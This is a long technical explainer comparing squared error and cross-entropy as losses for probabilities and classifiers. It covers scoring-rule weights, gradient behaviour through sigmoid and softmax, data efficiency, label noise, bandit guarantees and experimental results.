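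Comparing the thresholds gives the same answer. The forecast of 0.0001 misleads people with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01, such as an engineer who considers a missed failure 500 times as bad as a needless inspection. The forecast of 0.05 misleads people with thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05. The second range is about four times as wide, so it matters more under squared error, which weights all thresholds equally. Cross-entropy gives so much more weight to the lowest thresholds that the first range matters more.

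Both rules always rank two forecasters the same way on a single yes/no case, because whichever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome has the lower loss under both. The rankings can differ only when losses are averaged over several cases, because the rules give different relative weight to a small advantage on the 99 ordinary cases and a large disadvantage on the hundredth.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers such rankings a reason to stop using squared error to judge forecasts. In his main example, a forecast of 0 for an event that happens one time in ten has a better Brier score than a forecast of 1/4. He calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often, whereas 1/4 is merely inaccurate. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, state more generally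 that for any event with a true probability p below 0.5, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2p. They use p = 0.001, which is comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. At that probability, a forecast of 0.003 has a worse expected score than a forecast of 0.

Jewson acknowledges that his argument appeals to intuition and is not a mathematical proof. It also concerns only how the rules rank two wrong forecasts, since both rules give the true probability a better expected score than either forecast. The intuition is sound for people who would be badly harmed by a missed event. But someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.2 would do better with the forecast of 0, because the true probability is 0.1 and a forecast of 1/4 would lead them to act when they shouldn't.

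### What a confident mistake can cost

The two losses differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. The table shows both losses when an event happens despite a low forecast.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

For a yes/no event, squared error can't exceed 1, so lowering a forecast from 0.01 to 0 adds almost nothing to the loss if the event happens. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and that loss grows by 2.3 each time the forecast shrinks by a factor of ten. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1 except through rounding, so a network's cross-entropy is normally finite, but it can be very large.

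The weights explain this too. If the forecast is 0 and the event happens, people at every threshold have failed to act. Under squared error, their losses add up to 1. Under cross-entropy, the weights rise so steeply as the threshold approaches 0 that the total is infinite.

The log score's unlimited penalty makes its average less stable. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared several prediction methods on simulated data with both scores. In some conditions the error bars were much wider for the log score, because random forests (which average many decision trees) and occasionally standard regression produced extreme predictions. The two scores still led to largely the same conclusions about which methods were better.

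### Rare but grave events

Cross-entropy suits problems in which a small probability can justify a costly precaution. Serafini and colleagues suggest it for alarm systems that issue a warning when the probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence "may put lives at risk". They consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the log score for rare events, both because it is more sensitive to differences among probabilities close to 0 or 1 and because training and evaluation then use the same measure.

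Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution, even when both forecasts are equally far from the true probability. If an event has a 10% chance, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same excess squared error, but the excess cross-entropy is 0.021 for 5% and 0.011 for 15%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) compares several rules in this way and concludes that choosing one means deciding which departures from the truth to prefer.

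Another argument for cross-entropy applies when an event has more than two possible outcomes. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, whereas squared error also depends on how the forecaster spread the rest. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. A forecast of (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a squared error of 0.50, and a forecast of (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) has a squared error of about 0.41. The second forecast scores better even though it gave the correct class a lower probability. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam.

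Bickel checked how often this matters using five years of exams at Stanford University, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. He ranked the students by each rule and measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation between squared error and the log score was 0.991 for total exam scores and as low as 0.906 for individual questions. The exams were graded with the log score, so students had good reason to avoid the near-zero probabilities on which the rules differ most. An earlier experiment by Staël von Holstein used squared error to score 72 people's forecasts of share prices, and the correlation for average scores was only 0.864.

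### Mislabelled data

Cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident mistakes is useful only if the forecast is wrong, rather than the label. If a clerk records a healthy patient as ill, a network that correctly gave that patient a one-in-a-million risk incurs a cross-entropy of 13.8, as much as 20 forecasts of 50%. Its squared error is about 1, as much as four such forecasts. Buja and colleagues describe a family of losses, devised by Basu and others, that runs from cross-entropy to squared error. Cross-entropy is at the efficient end, making the best use of data when the model is correct, and squared error is at the robust end.

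Suppose that a disease affects 0.1% of patients and that clerks enter 1% of all diagnoses the wrong way round. The recorded rate is then 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, and most of the recorded cases are errors. Measured against these records, a correct forecast of 0.001 has a better squared error than a forecast of 0.025, which is 25 times too high, but a worse cross-entropy. The excess squared error is about 0.0001 for the correct forecast and 0.0002 for the other, while the excess cross-entropy is about 0.016 and 0.005, respectively.

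Squared error is only more tolerant of the faulty records here. It doesn't correct them, and a forecast of 0 would also beat 0.025. Moreover, both losses have their minimum at the recorded rate of 1.1%, so a flexible network with plenty of data would learn that rate under either loss. Recovering the true rate requires an estimate of how often the clerks err. If they reverse a share e of the labels regardless of the patient, the recorded rate is r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and solving for p gives

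p = (r − e) / (1 − 2e).

With the unrounded recorded rate of 0.01098 and e = 0.01, this returns 0.001.

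## Why can squared error train more slowly?

Squared error and cross-entropy have their lowest expected values at the same probability, but gradient descent can take longer to reach it with squared error. The size of each step is proportional to the slope of the loss, so training can stall wherever the loss is nearly flat, even far from the minimum. When the output passes through a sigmoid, squared error is nearly flat where the network is confident but wrong.

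### The slope of each loss

A network's weights affect the loss only through the logit z, so the slope of the loss with respect to z scales every change that a training case makes to the weights. By the chain rule, this slope equals the slope of the loss with respect to the output q times the sigmoid's slope, q(1 − q).

For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to q is (q − y) / (q(1 − q)). Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope cancels the denominator. For squared error, the slope with respect to q is 2(q − y), and nothing cancels. The results are

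cross-entropy: dL/dz = q − y

squared error: dL/dz = 2(q − y)q(1 − q).

The table shows the size of each slope when the event happens (y = 1).

| Logit z | Output q | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.025 |

The slope of cross-entropy grows with the error, but the slope of squared error is largest at q = 1/3 and shrinks as the output gets worse than that. At a logit of −5, where the network gives the outcome that occurred less than a 1% chance, the slope of squared error is about 75 times smaller than that of cross-entropy.

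The sigmoid is almost flat at −5, so raising the logit from −5 to −4.9 moves the output only from 0.0067 to 0.0074. Squared error depends on the output's distance from 1, which hardly changes, so it falls by 0.0014. But the output has grown by about a tenth, so cross-entropy, which depends on the output's logarithm, falls by 0.099.

### How long does a confident mistake last?

To see what this does to training, suppose gradient descent acts directly on the logit and takes infinitely small steps, so that z changes at the rate −dL/dz. With y = 1, the time needed to move a small distance dz is dz divided by the size of the slope. Adding up these times along the path from a starting logit of −a to 0 gives

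cross-entropy: a + 1 − e^(−a)

squared error: ½(e^a + 3a + 2.5 − 3e^(−a) − ½e^(−2a)).

The first time grows in proportion to a, while the second grows exponentially.

| Starting logit | Starting output | Time to reach 0.5, cross-entropy | Time to reach 0.5, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 6.0 | 83 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 11 | about 11,000 |

Of the 83 time units that squared error needs from −5, it spends 48 on getting to −4.

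A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the step size for squared error would make its steps equal to those of cross-entropy at a logit of 0, but at a logit of −5 they would still be about 38 times smaller. A step size large enough to correct the worst mistakes quickly would be far too large for other examples.

The sigmoid also slows squared-error training near the minimum when the outcome is uncertain. For an event with probability p, the average slope is q − p for cross-entropy and 2(q − p)q(1 − q) for squared error. Once q is close to p, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, at a rate of p(1 − p) for cross-entropy and 2p²(1 − p)² for squared error. Cross-entropy is therefore twice as fast when p is 0.5 and about 50 times as fast when p is 0.01.

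In a real network, all the cases share the same weights, so learning from other cases may pull a badly wrong logit back towards the middle. Networks also usually start with small random weights, which put the logits of a yes/no output near 0, where squared error is only mildly slower. AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the results of games well, even though its value output was trained with squared error through tanh, whose slope also vanishes at both extremes.

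### Can squared error get stuck?

A convex function curves upwards everywhere, so it has no separate valleys in which gradient descent could settle short of the lowest point. Cross-entropy is convex in the logit, because its second derivative is q(1 − q), which is always positive. For squared error with y = 1, the second derivative is

d²L/dz² = 2q(1 − q)²(3q − 1).

This is negative wherever q is below 1/3, so the curve bends downwards there and flattens as the output gets worse. When y = 0, the same happens wherever q is above 2/3.

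In logistic regression, which has a sigmoid but no hidden layers, the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. The average cross-entropy is then convex in the weights too, but the average squared error is not, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) explains.

Squared error can lead gradient descent away from a good solution, even in a model with a single weight w and logit z = wx. Suppose the two training cases are x = 1 with y = 1, and x = 10 with y = 0. If training starts at w = 1, the output is 0.73 for the first case, which is on the right side of 0.5, and 0.99995 for the second, which is badly wrong. Under squared error, the second case contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so gradient descent raises w to improve the first. The total loss falls from 1.07 towards 1 as w grows without limit, although it would be only 0.32 at w = −0.2. Under cross-entropy, the second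 case dominates the gradient from the start, so gradient descent lowers w to the minimum at about −0.28.

If the second label is a clerical error, though, leaving that case alone may be the better result.

With hidden layers, neither loss is convex in the weights, so cross-entropy no longer guarantees that gradient descent finds the lowest point. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) describes an earlier theoretical analysis that nonetheless concluded that squared error has more local minima and that cross-entropy has a steeper surface, which may explain why gradient descent is often faster with cross-entropy.

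### The pairing of loss and output function

The slow training comes from combining squared error with a sigmoid. The sigmoid works well with cross-entropy, and squared error works well with a linear output, where q is the raw number z itself. In that case dq/dz is 1, so the slope of squared error is 2(q − y), which is again proportional to the error, and the loss is convex in z.

We can also derive cross-entropy by starting from the sigmoid, as *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) does, and looking for a loss whose slope with respect to z is q − y. The slope of that loss with respect to q must be (q − y) / (q(1 − q)). For y = 1 this is −1/q, which integrates to −log q. For y = 0 it is 1/(1 − q), which integrates to −log(1 − q). These are the two terms of cross-entropy.

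The same method gives a matching loss for any smooth, increasing output function. In Miller and colleagues' formula, the slope of a suitable loss with respect to q is G(q)(q − y), and the loss matches the output function if G(q) is 1 divided by dq/dz. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) builds both standard pairs from Fenchel–Young losses, a family in which one convex function determines both the loss and the output function. Taking half the squared length of the output vector as that function gives squared error with a linear output, and taking negative entropy gives cross-entropy with softmax. *Selective Matching Losses* (2025) warns that cross-entropy can become non-convex with certain modified versions of the sigmoid or softmax.

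The next table compares three pairings for an event that always happens. It uses the same continuous gradient descent as before.

| Pairing | Time from 0.0067 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, sigmoid | 6.0 | 103 |
| Squared error, sigmoid | 83 | 2,604 |
| Squared error, linear output | 0.34 | 2.0 |

The times for the linear output are not directly comparable with the others, because moving it by 1 covers the whole range of probabilities, whereas a logit has to move much further. How the times grow matters more. With a linear output, the error halves every 0.35 time units throughout training. With cross-entropy through a sigmoid, progress slows near the end because the logit has to go to infinity for the output to reach 1.

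A linear output can fall below 0 or above 1, so developers need a rule for turning such values into probabilities. Squared error also penalises a linear output for overshooting. If the event happens, an output of 1.5 incurs a loss of 0.25, the same as an output of 0.5, even though 1.5 correctly predicts the event by a wide margin.

Tyagi, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Making Sigmoid-MSE Great Again*, remove this penalty with a method called output reset. When the output for the correct class exceeds its target, or the output for a wrong class falls below its target, they replace the target with the output itself, so the error becomes zero. The best output for any uncertain event is still its probability p, because the loss is unchanged between 0 and 1 and the remaining penalty still pushes outputs back into that range. They also propose a stricter version that removes all error from cases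 the network already classifies correctly. With that version, the outputs no longer estimate probabilities, because the loss tracks the error rate. They report that squared error with sigmoid outputs and output reset matched softmax cross-entropy in accuracy and speed of convergence on three standard sets of small images.

### Why many classes make it worse

With several classes and a softmax, cross-entropy keeps its simple form. Its slope with respect to the logit of class i is qᵢ − yᵢ. For squared error, changing one logit changes every output, and the slope becomes

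dL/dzᵢ = 2qᵢ[(qᵢ − yᵢ) − Σₖ qₖ(qₖ − yₖ)].

The factor qᵢ at the front makes the slope small whenever the network gives class i a low probability, even if class i is correct. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the network outputs probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The magnitude of the slope for the correct class is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.039 under squared error.

Squared error can also train slowly at the start, before the network has made any confident mistakes. A network with K classes and small random weights initially gives each class a probability of about 1/K. The sum in the formula is then zero, and the slope for the correct class has a size of (2/K)(1 − 1/K). With 1,000 classes, that is about 0.002, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) shows that the squared length of the cross-entropy gradient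 across all the logits is initially 1 − 1/K, so it stays close to 1 as the number of classes grows.

Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, worked out how much time this costs over a whole training run. They studied a model without hidden layers in which each class has its own direction in the input space, with no overlap between classes, and trained it by continuous gradient descent from zero weights. If a class makes up a share π of the data, the probability r that the model gives to it when it is correct grows at a rate proportional to

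cross-entropy: πr(1 − r)²

squared error through softmax: πr²(1 − r)³.

When r is small, the first rate, for cross-entropy, is roughly πr, so r grows exponentially and takes a time of order (log K)/π to rise from 1/K to one half. The second rate, for squared error through softmax, is roughly πr², which is much slower at first, and the same rise takes a time of order K/π. With squared error on linear outputs, the time for the output to reach one half is of order 1/π, regardless of the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, the formulas give about 7.9/π for cross-entropy, 510/π for squared error through softmax and 0.35/π for squared error on linear outputs, with both squared errors on the same scale.

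The order is the same late in training: the remaining error 1 − r shrinks exponentially under squared error on linear outputs, like 1/t under cross-entropy, and like 1/√t under squared error through softmax. Tsiolis and colleagues do not consider the comparison with linear outputs fair, because those outputs don't form a probability distribution and cross-entropy can't evaluate them.

In all three cases, the model learns common classes before rare ones. An experiment tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by resampling it so that some classes were much rarer than others and training only the last layer of an existing network. The network did learn more frequent classes first, but the time to learn a class grew roughly as the predicted time raised to the power 1.16 to 1.18, rather than in proportion to it. The experiment tested only the prediction for cross-entropy,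 so the factor of K for squared error remains a result about an idealised model.

### An early test on speech and handwriting

*Cross-entropy vs. squared error training* (Golik, Doetsch and Ney, 2013) had reported the problem in practice before this theory. Earlier comparisons had mostly used small tasks or synthetic data, whereas Golik et al. trained networks for speech and handwriting recognition with each loss. They used a softmax output in both cases so that only the loss would differ.

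The speech network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units and was trained on 50 hours of English recordings. For each short slice of sound, it estimated the probabilities of 4,500 classes of speech sound. The handwriting network was recurrent, so it carried information along the line of text, and it estimated the probabilities of 79 characters. Other software combined these probabilities with a model of which words tend to follow each other. The table gives the resulting word error rates on test data.

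| Training | Speech | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy from random weights | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| Squared error from random weights | 47.4% | 24.4% |
| Cross-entropy, then squared error | 30.5% | 21.9% |

Starting from random weights, networks trained with squared error did much worse on speech and somewhat worse on handwriting than those trained with cross-entropy. The handwriting network needed 25 epochs (passes through the training data) with squared error and only 5 with cross-entropy. Both speech networks trained for 15 epochs, but the one using squared error stopped improving at a much worse solution rather than just taking longer.

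Golik and colleagues searched over step sizes, ranges of starting weights and stopping rules for the squared-error speech network, in case their original settings had favored cross-entropy. They settled on a slightly larger step size and much smaller batches, but the gap remained. In a sample of the training data, many misclassified slices had a slope close to zero under squared error, as the softmax formula predicts.

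The number of classes may also explain why speech suffered more. If the starting outputs are spread evenly across the classes, the slope for the correct class under squared error is about 0.025 with 79 classes and 0.0004 with 4,500. But the two networks also differed in design and data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

The last row of the table shows that squared error was useful after training with cross-entropy. Golik and colleagues trained with cross-entropy until further training brought no benefit, then switched to squared error. The speech network needed only three more epochs. Both word error rates fell, although by less than one percentage point, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The improvement fits the analysis of the slopes, because after training with cross-entropy, fewer cases lie on the flat part of squared error and its slow start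 no longer matters.

### Results that point the other way

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, cite a contrary result from Sangari and Sethares (2015), who analysed softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression. They found that squared error could reduce the variance of the estimated weights to the same level as cross-entropy in half as many iterations of gradient descent. This result concerns the precision of the estimated weights, whereas Golik and colleagues measured recognition errors in networks with hidden layers. The number of iterations also depends on the step size. For a single logit with equal steps, the slope given above is at least twice as large for cross-entropy, so Sangari and Sethares's result probably depends on the step sizes or the stage of training they compared.

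Squared error through a softmax can also work on a fairly large problem. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The experiment multiplied the gradient by the number of classes and otherwise kept the settings designed for cross-entropy. The network reached 67.78% accuracy, against 68.18% for cross-entropy. Squared error was slightly more accurate when 20% or 40% of the training labels were wrong, but it failed to converge when 80% were wrong.

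Hui and Belkin avoided the problem by removing the softmax, which they found "appears to impede optimization". With linear outputs, squared error trained about as fast as cross-entropy on two-class tasks, but more slowly with 1,000 classes. The 1,000-class result conflicts with the idealised model of Tsiolis and colleagues, in which linear outputs train the fastest of the three for any number of classes. That model has no hidden layers, and its classes never overlap.

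Cross-entropy can also have flat regions. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions between the layers, trained on classes that it can separate perfectly. Under cross-entropy, the logits grow without limit, and training slows exponentially as they grow. From unfavourable starting weights, the network can stay for a very long time near a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its minimum. Squared error on linear outputs does not produce these long plateaus. The paper also shows that small random starting weights steer the network away from such regions, which would explain why developers rarely encounter them.

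## Which loss makes better use of limited data?

A model that minimizes its training loss can still give estimates far from the true probabilities, because the minimum depends on which cases are in the sample. If the model has the right form and the labels are correct, cross-entropy gets at least as close to the true probabilities as squared error on average when the sample is large. To match it, squared error needs anywhere from the same amount of data to several times as much. When the model's form or the labels are wrong, squared error can do better.

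### Cross-entropy as maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a dataset is the probability a model gives to all the observed outcomes together. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 on one day and 0.3 on another, and it rains only on the first, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The negative logarithm of 0.56 is 0.58, which is the sum of the two days' cross-entropies, 0.223 and 0.357. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the weights that minimise cross-entropy also maximise the likelihood.

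A standard theorem of statistics shows that if some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, no regular estimator has a lower variance in large samples than maximum likelihood, which here means minimizing cross-entropy. ("Regular" excludes estimators built to do unusually well at a few special values.) Estimates from squared error also approach the true probabilities as data accumulate, but they may vary more from sample to sample.

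Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a model's output can be set separately for every input, minimizing either loss gives the average outcome observed at each input. The two losses give different answers only when inputs share weights, so that improving the fit for one input can worsen it for another.

### How much more data does squared error need?

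Suppose a hospital adopts a risk model developed elsewhere. It trusts the model's estimates of how risk differs between patients, but its own patients may be sicker or healthier overall. It therefore adds the same unknown number θ to every patient's logit and estimates θ from its own records.

Let pᵢ be the true risk of patient i and vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) the variance of that patient's outcome. At the minimum of each loss, the slopes for all patients add up to zero:

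cross-entropy: Σ(yᵢ − qᵢ) = 0

squared error: Σ(yᵢ − qᵢ)qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = 0.

If the estimate of θ is off by a small amount δ, each output is off by about vᵢδ. Substituting pᵢ + vᵢδ for qᵢ and solving for δ gives

cross-entropy: δ ≈ Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σvᵢ

squared error: δ ≈ Σvᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σvᵢ².

Since yᵢ − pᵢ has variance vᵢ, the variances of the two estimates are

cross-entropy: 1 / Σvᵢ

squared error: Σvᵢ³ / (Σvᵢ²)².

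The second variance is never smaller than the first. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σaᵢbᵢ)² is at most Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ². Setting aᵢ = √vᵢ and bᵢ = vᵢ√vᵢ gives (Σvᵢ²)² ≤ Σvᵢ × Σvᵢ³, which rearranges to the claim. The variances are equal only if every patient has the same v.

Now suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients have a risk of 0.01 and the other 50 have a risk of 0.5. The variance of the estimate is 0.046 with cross-entropy and 0.076 with squared error, so squared error needs about 65% more patients to be equally precise. Squared error gives each high-risk patient about 25 times the weight of a low-risk one, because v is 0.25 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. The low-risk patients therefore get little weight, but there are so many of them that they provide 43% of the information about θ. As a result, squared error with all 1,000 patients is only slightly more precise than cross-entropy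 with just the 50 high-risk ones, which has a variance of 0.080.

| Share of patients with a risk of 0.5 (the rest have 0.01) | Data needed with squared error, relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 times |
| 5% | 1.65 times |
| 1% | 3.7 times |
| 0.1% | 6.5 times |
| None | 1 time |

The last row shows that rare outcomes alone don't put squared error at a disadvantage. Squared error needs the extra data when a few very uncertain cases are mixed with many nearly certain ones.

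Cross-entropy avoids the problem by correcting for the uneven noise. Its slope with respect to the output is half that of squared error, divided by q(1 − q), the variance that the model predicts for the outcome. Weighted least squares makes the same correction by giving noisier observations less weight. Buja and colleagues show that repeating weighted least squares, with the weights recalculated from the new outputs after each fit, is also a practical way to minimise any proper scoring rule.

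These figures apply to models with few weights and many cases, such as logistic regression. The theorem behind the figures assumes a fixed number of weights and a single best setting. Large neural networks often have more weights than training cases, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so we can't use the theorem to determine which loss is more efficient for them.

### When the model can't match the truth

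Neither loss can recover the true probabilities if the model family doesn't contain them, as Mey and Loog (2021) note in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*. With more data, training converges to an approximation that depends on the loss.

Suppose the imported risk model is wrong about how patients differ, and the low-risk patients have a risk of 3% rather than 1%. Adjusting θ raises or lowers everyone's logit together, so the hospital can't correct one group without distorting the other. If 95% of patients are in the low-risk group and the hospital has unlimited data, the outputs would be as follows.

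| Group | True risk | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| High-risk patients | 50% | 68% | 52% |

The squared-error model is nearly right about the high-risk group but understates the risk of the low-risk group by almost a factor of three. The cross-entropy model is closer for the low-risk group but far off for the high-risk group. Which model is better depends on the decision. A doctor who orders a cheap test whenever the risk exceeds 2% should test everyone, but would do so only with the cross-entropy model. A surgeon who operates only when the risk exceeds 60% should operate on no one, but would operate on the whole high-risk group with the cross-entropy model.

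A more flexible model reduces the conflict. Boosting, which typically adds up many small decision trees, uses a loss that gives even more weight to extreme probabilities than cross-entropy does. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite this loss because the model is so flexible that the loss does little harm. They would not expect the same loss to do better than cross-entropy with a linear model.

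### When the labels are wrong

If clerks at the hospital with true risks of 1% and 50% enter 1% of all outcomes the wrong way round, the recorded rate nearly doubles to 1.98% in the low-risk group but stays at 50% in the high-risk group. The model then can't match the recorded rates in both groups, even though it could match the true ones.

With unlimited data, cross-entropy would give risks of 1.5% and 60%, and squared error would give 1.03% and 51%. Squared error is much closer to the truth because it gives little weight to the low-risk patients, who have the misleading records. The next table shows the typical error in θ with 1,000 patients, calculated from large-sample approximations that include random variation and the lasting error from wrong labels.

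| Labels | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1% reversed | 0.45 | 0.28 |

In this example, one wrong label in a hundred is enough to make squared error the better choice, but the result depends on where the mistakes are. If the clerks instead missed a fifth of the illnesses in the high-risk group and made no other errors, cross-entropy would estimate that group's risk at 44% and squared error at 40%, while the true risk is 50%. Squared error does worse because it relies on the patients whose records are wrong.

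The earlier experiment on photographs in 100 classes gives some support to squared error under random mistakes, but it measured accuracy rather than the quality of the probabilities.

### Guarantees when costs are small

Many systems use predictions to choose actions, such as which advertisement to show. In *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) consider a learner that predicts a cost between 0 and 1 for each action and takes the action with the lowest prediction. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, for example, its expected value is the probability of failure. They ask how far the learner's average cost exceeds the best possible policy's after n training cases, assuming that one of the candidate functions gives the true expected costs.

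In the worst case, this excess shrinks like 1/√n with either loss. With cross-entropy, it is at most of order √(L/n) + 1/n, where L is the average cost of the best policy. If L is close to zero, the excess shrinks like 1/n, so 10,000 cases would reduce it to about 0.0001 rather than 0.01, ignoring constants.

Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that squared error can't match this in general. Their counterexample has only two inputs, two actions and two candidate functions. For a sample of n cases, the best policy's loss is at most 128/n, but squared error has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing a policy whose loss is at least 1/(32√n) higher. The proof covers only samples of more than 100 million cases, so it establishes the rate of improvement but not the size of the difference in ordinary samples.

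*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, with rewards close to the maximum of 1 instead of costs close to 0. With n = 100, a common input makes up 99% of cases and always has a reward of 0.995. A rare input makes up the other 1%, and its reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between the true function, which predicts 0.995 for the common input and 0.5 for the rare one, and a false function, which predicts about 0.962 and 0.

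About 18% of the time, the sample contains the rare input exactly once, with a payoff of 0. The true function then has a total squared error of 0.25, all from that one case. The false function's total is 0.11, from small errors on the 99 common cases, so minimizing squared error selects the false function. Minimizing cross-entropy selects the true function. The false function's cross-entropy is 0.69 lower on the rare case but about 2.3 higher on the common cases, because cross-entropy penalizes even small errors heavily near 1.

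One noisy case has outweighed 99 cases with no noise. Foster and Krishnamurthy identify this as the general weakness of squared error, whose accuracy can depend on the noise at the noisiest input rather than on the average noise. When costs lie between 0 and 1, a low average cost guarantees low average noise, because the variance of a cost can't exceed its mean. Weighted least squares could use this fact if the learner knew the variance at each input, but cross-entropy uses it without needing the variances.

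The proof turns on a step that relates errors in the predictions to errors in the decisions. Let p be the true expected cost of an action and q the predicted one. The excess cost of the learner's policy is at most twice the average of |q − p| over the actions taken by the learner or by the best policy, whichever average is larger. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

(average of |q − p|)² ≤ average of (q + p) × average of (q − p)²/(q + p).

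The first factor on the right is small when costs are small. The second is at most twice the excess cross-entropy, and training with cross-entropy makes it shrink like 1/n. Training with squared error bounds only the average of (q − p)², which doesn't shrink faster than 1/n when costs are small, so its square root gives a rate of 1/√n.

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) surveys such results and adds a third method, which predicts the whole distribution of costs by maximum likelihood. It achieves the 1/n rate whenever costs vary little, even if they are high. For yes/no outcomes, this method is the same as cross-entropy, because the probability of a yes determines the whole distribution.

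The guarantees are harder to obtain when the learner gathers its own data by trying actions. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) write in *Eluder dimension* that many earlier results for this setting contain a hidden factor that can grow exponentially with the range of the logits. Very small costs require very negative logits, so this factor can cancel the whole benefit. Their analysis moves the factor to a part of the bound that matters less as data accumulate.

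### Tests on decision problems

Foster and Krishnamurthy tested the losses on more than 500 classification datasets. The learner chose a class for each case and found out only whether that choice was correct. To compare two methods, they took the number of datasets on which one was significantly better and subtracted the number on which it was significantly worse. Switching from squared error to cross-entropy gave a difference of +55, and their new rule for exploring actions added only 11 more. However, the squared-error version used a linear output and the cross-entropy version used a sigmoid, so the loss may not account for the whole improvement.

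Ayoub and colleagues (2024) used a sigmoid with both losses. In one task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to reach a hilltop within 800 steps, with a penalty of 1 for failure. The training data came from random driving, which rarely succeeds. With cross-entropy, the program learned a nearly optimal policy from data that included a single successful run. Squared error led to much higher penalties, but its results improved as the number of successes in the data rose. The optimiser may have contributed to this gap, because squared error isn't convex when combined with a sigmoid, so the optimiser might not have found its lowest point. When the researchers trained deep networks on two Atari games, cross-entropy was better on one and about equal on the other.

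In the 2025 paper, Ayoub and colleagues used methods guaranteed to reach the minimum of each loss, which removed the doubt about the optimiser. The task was to balance a pole, and the model predicted future reward from a fixed set of features. Cross-entropy produced fewer failures than squared error when the set of features was small. With a larger set, the two performed similarly, although cross-entropy still learned faster.

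## Which loss gives more accurate classifiers?

Most developers judge a classifier by its accuracy. In the broadest comparison of the two losses, they produced classifiers of nearly equal accuracy. Squared error did slightly better on most language and speech tasks, while cross-entropy did clearly better with one image network. A more accurate classifier does not necessarily give better probabilities.

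### Results on language, speech and images

Hui and Belkin took ten network designs and their settings from published work that used cross-entropy, then trained them with each loss from five random starts. They stopped cross-entropy training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs in a row. They tried the same rule for squared error, and also tried stopping after the number of epochs that cross-entropy had needed, so that squared error couldn't benefit from longer training.

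The table gives some of the average results. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, and in QQP it is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Enwik8 involves predicting pieces of Wikipedia text, and Librispeech consists of recorded audiobooks. BERT is a language model that had already been trained on a large body of text, while LSTM networks process a sentence one word at a time.

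| Task and network | Classes | Squared error | Squared error, same epochs as cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy (higher is better)* | | | | |
| MRPC, LSTM+CNN | 2 | 73.2% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| MRPC, BERT | 2 | 83.8% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| QQP, LSTM+CNN | 2 | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Enwik8, Transformer-XL | 204 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 76.2% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
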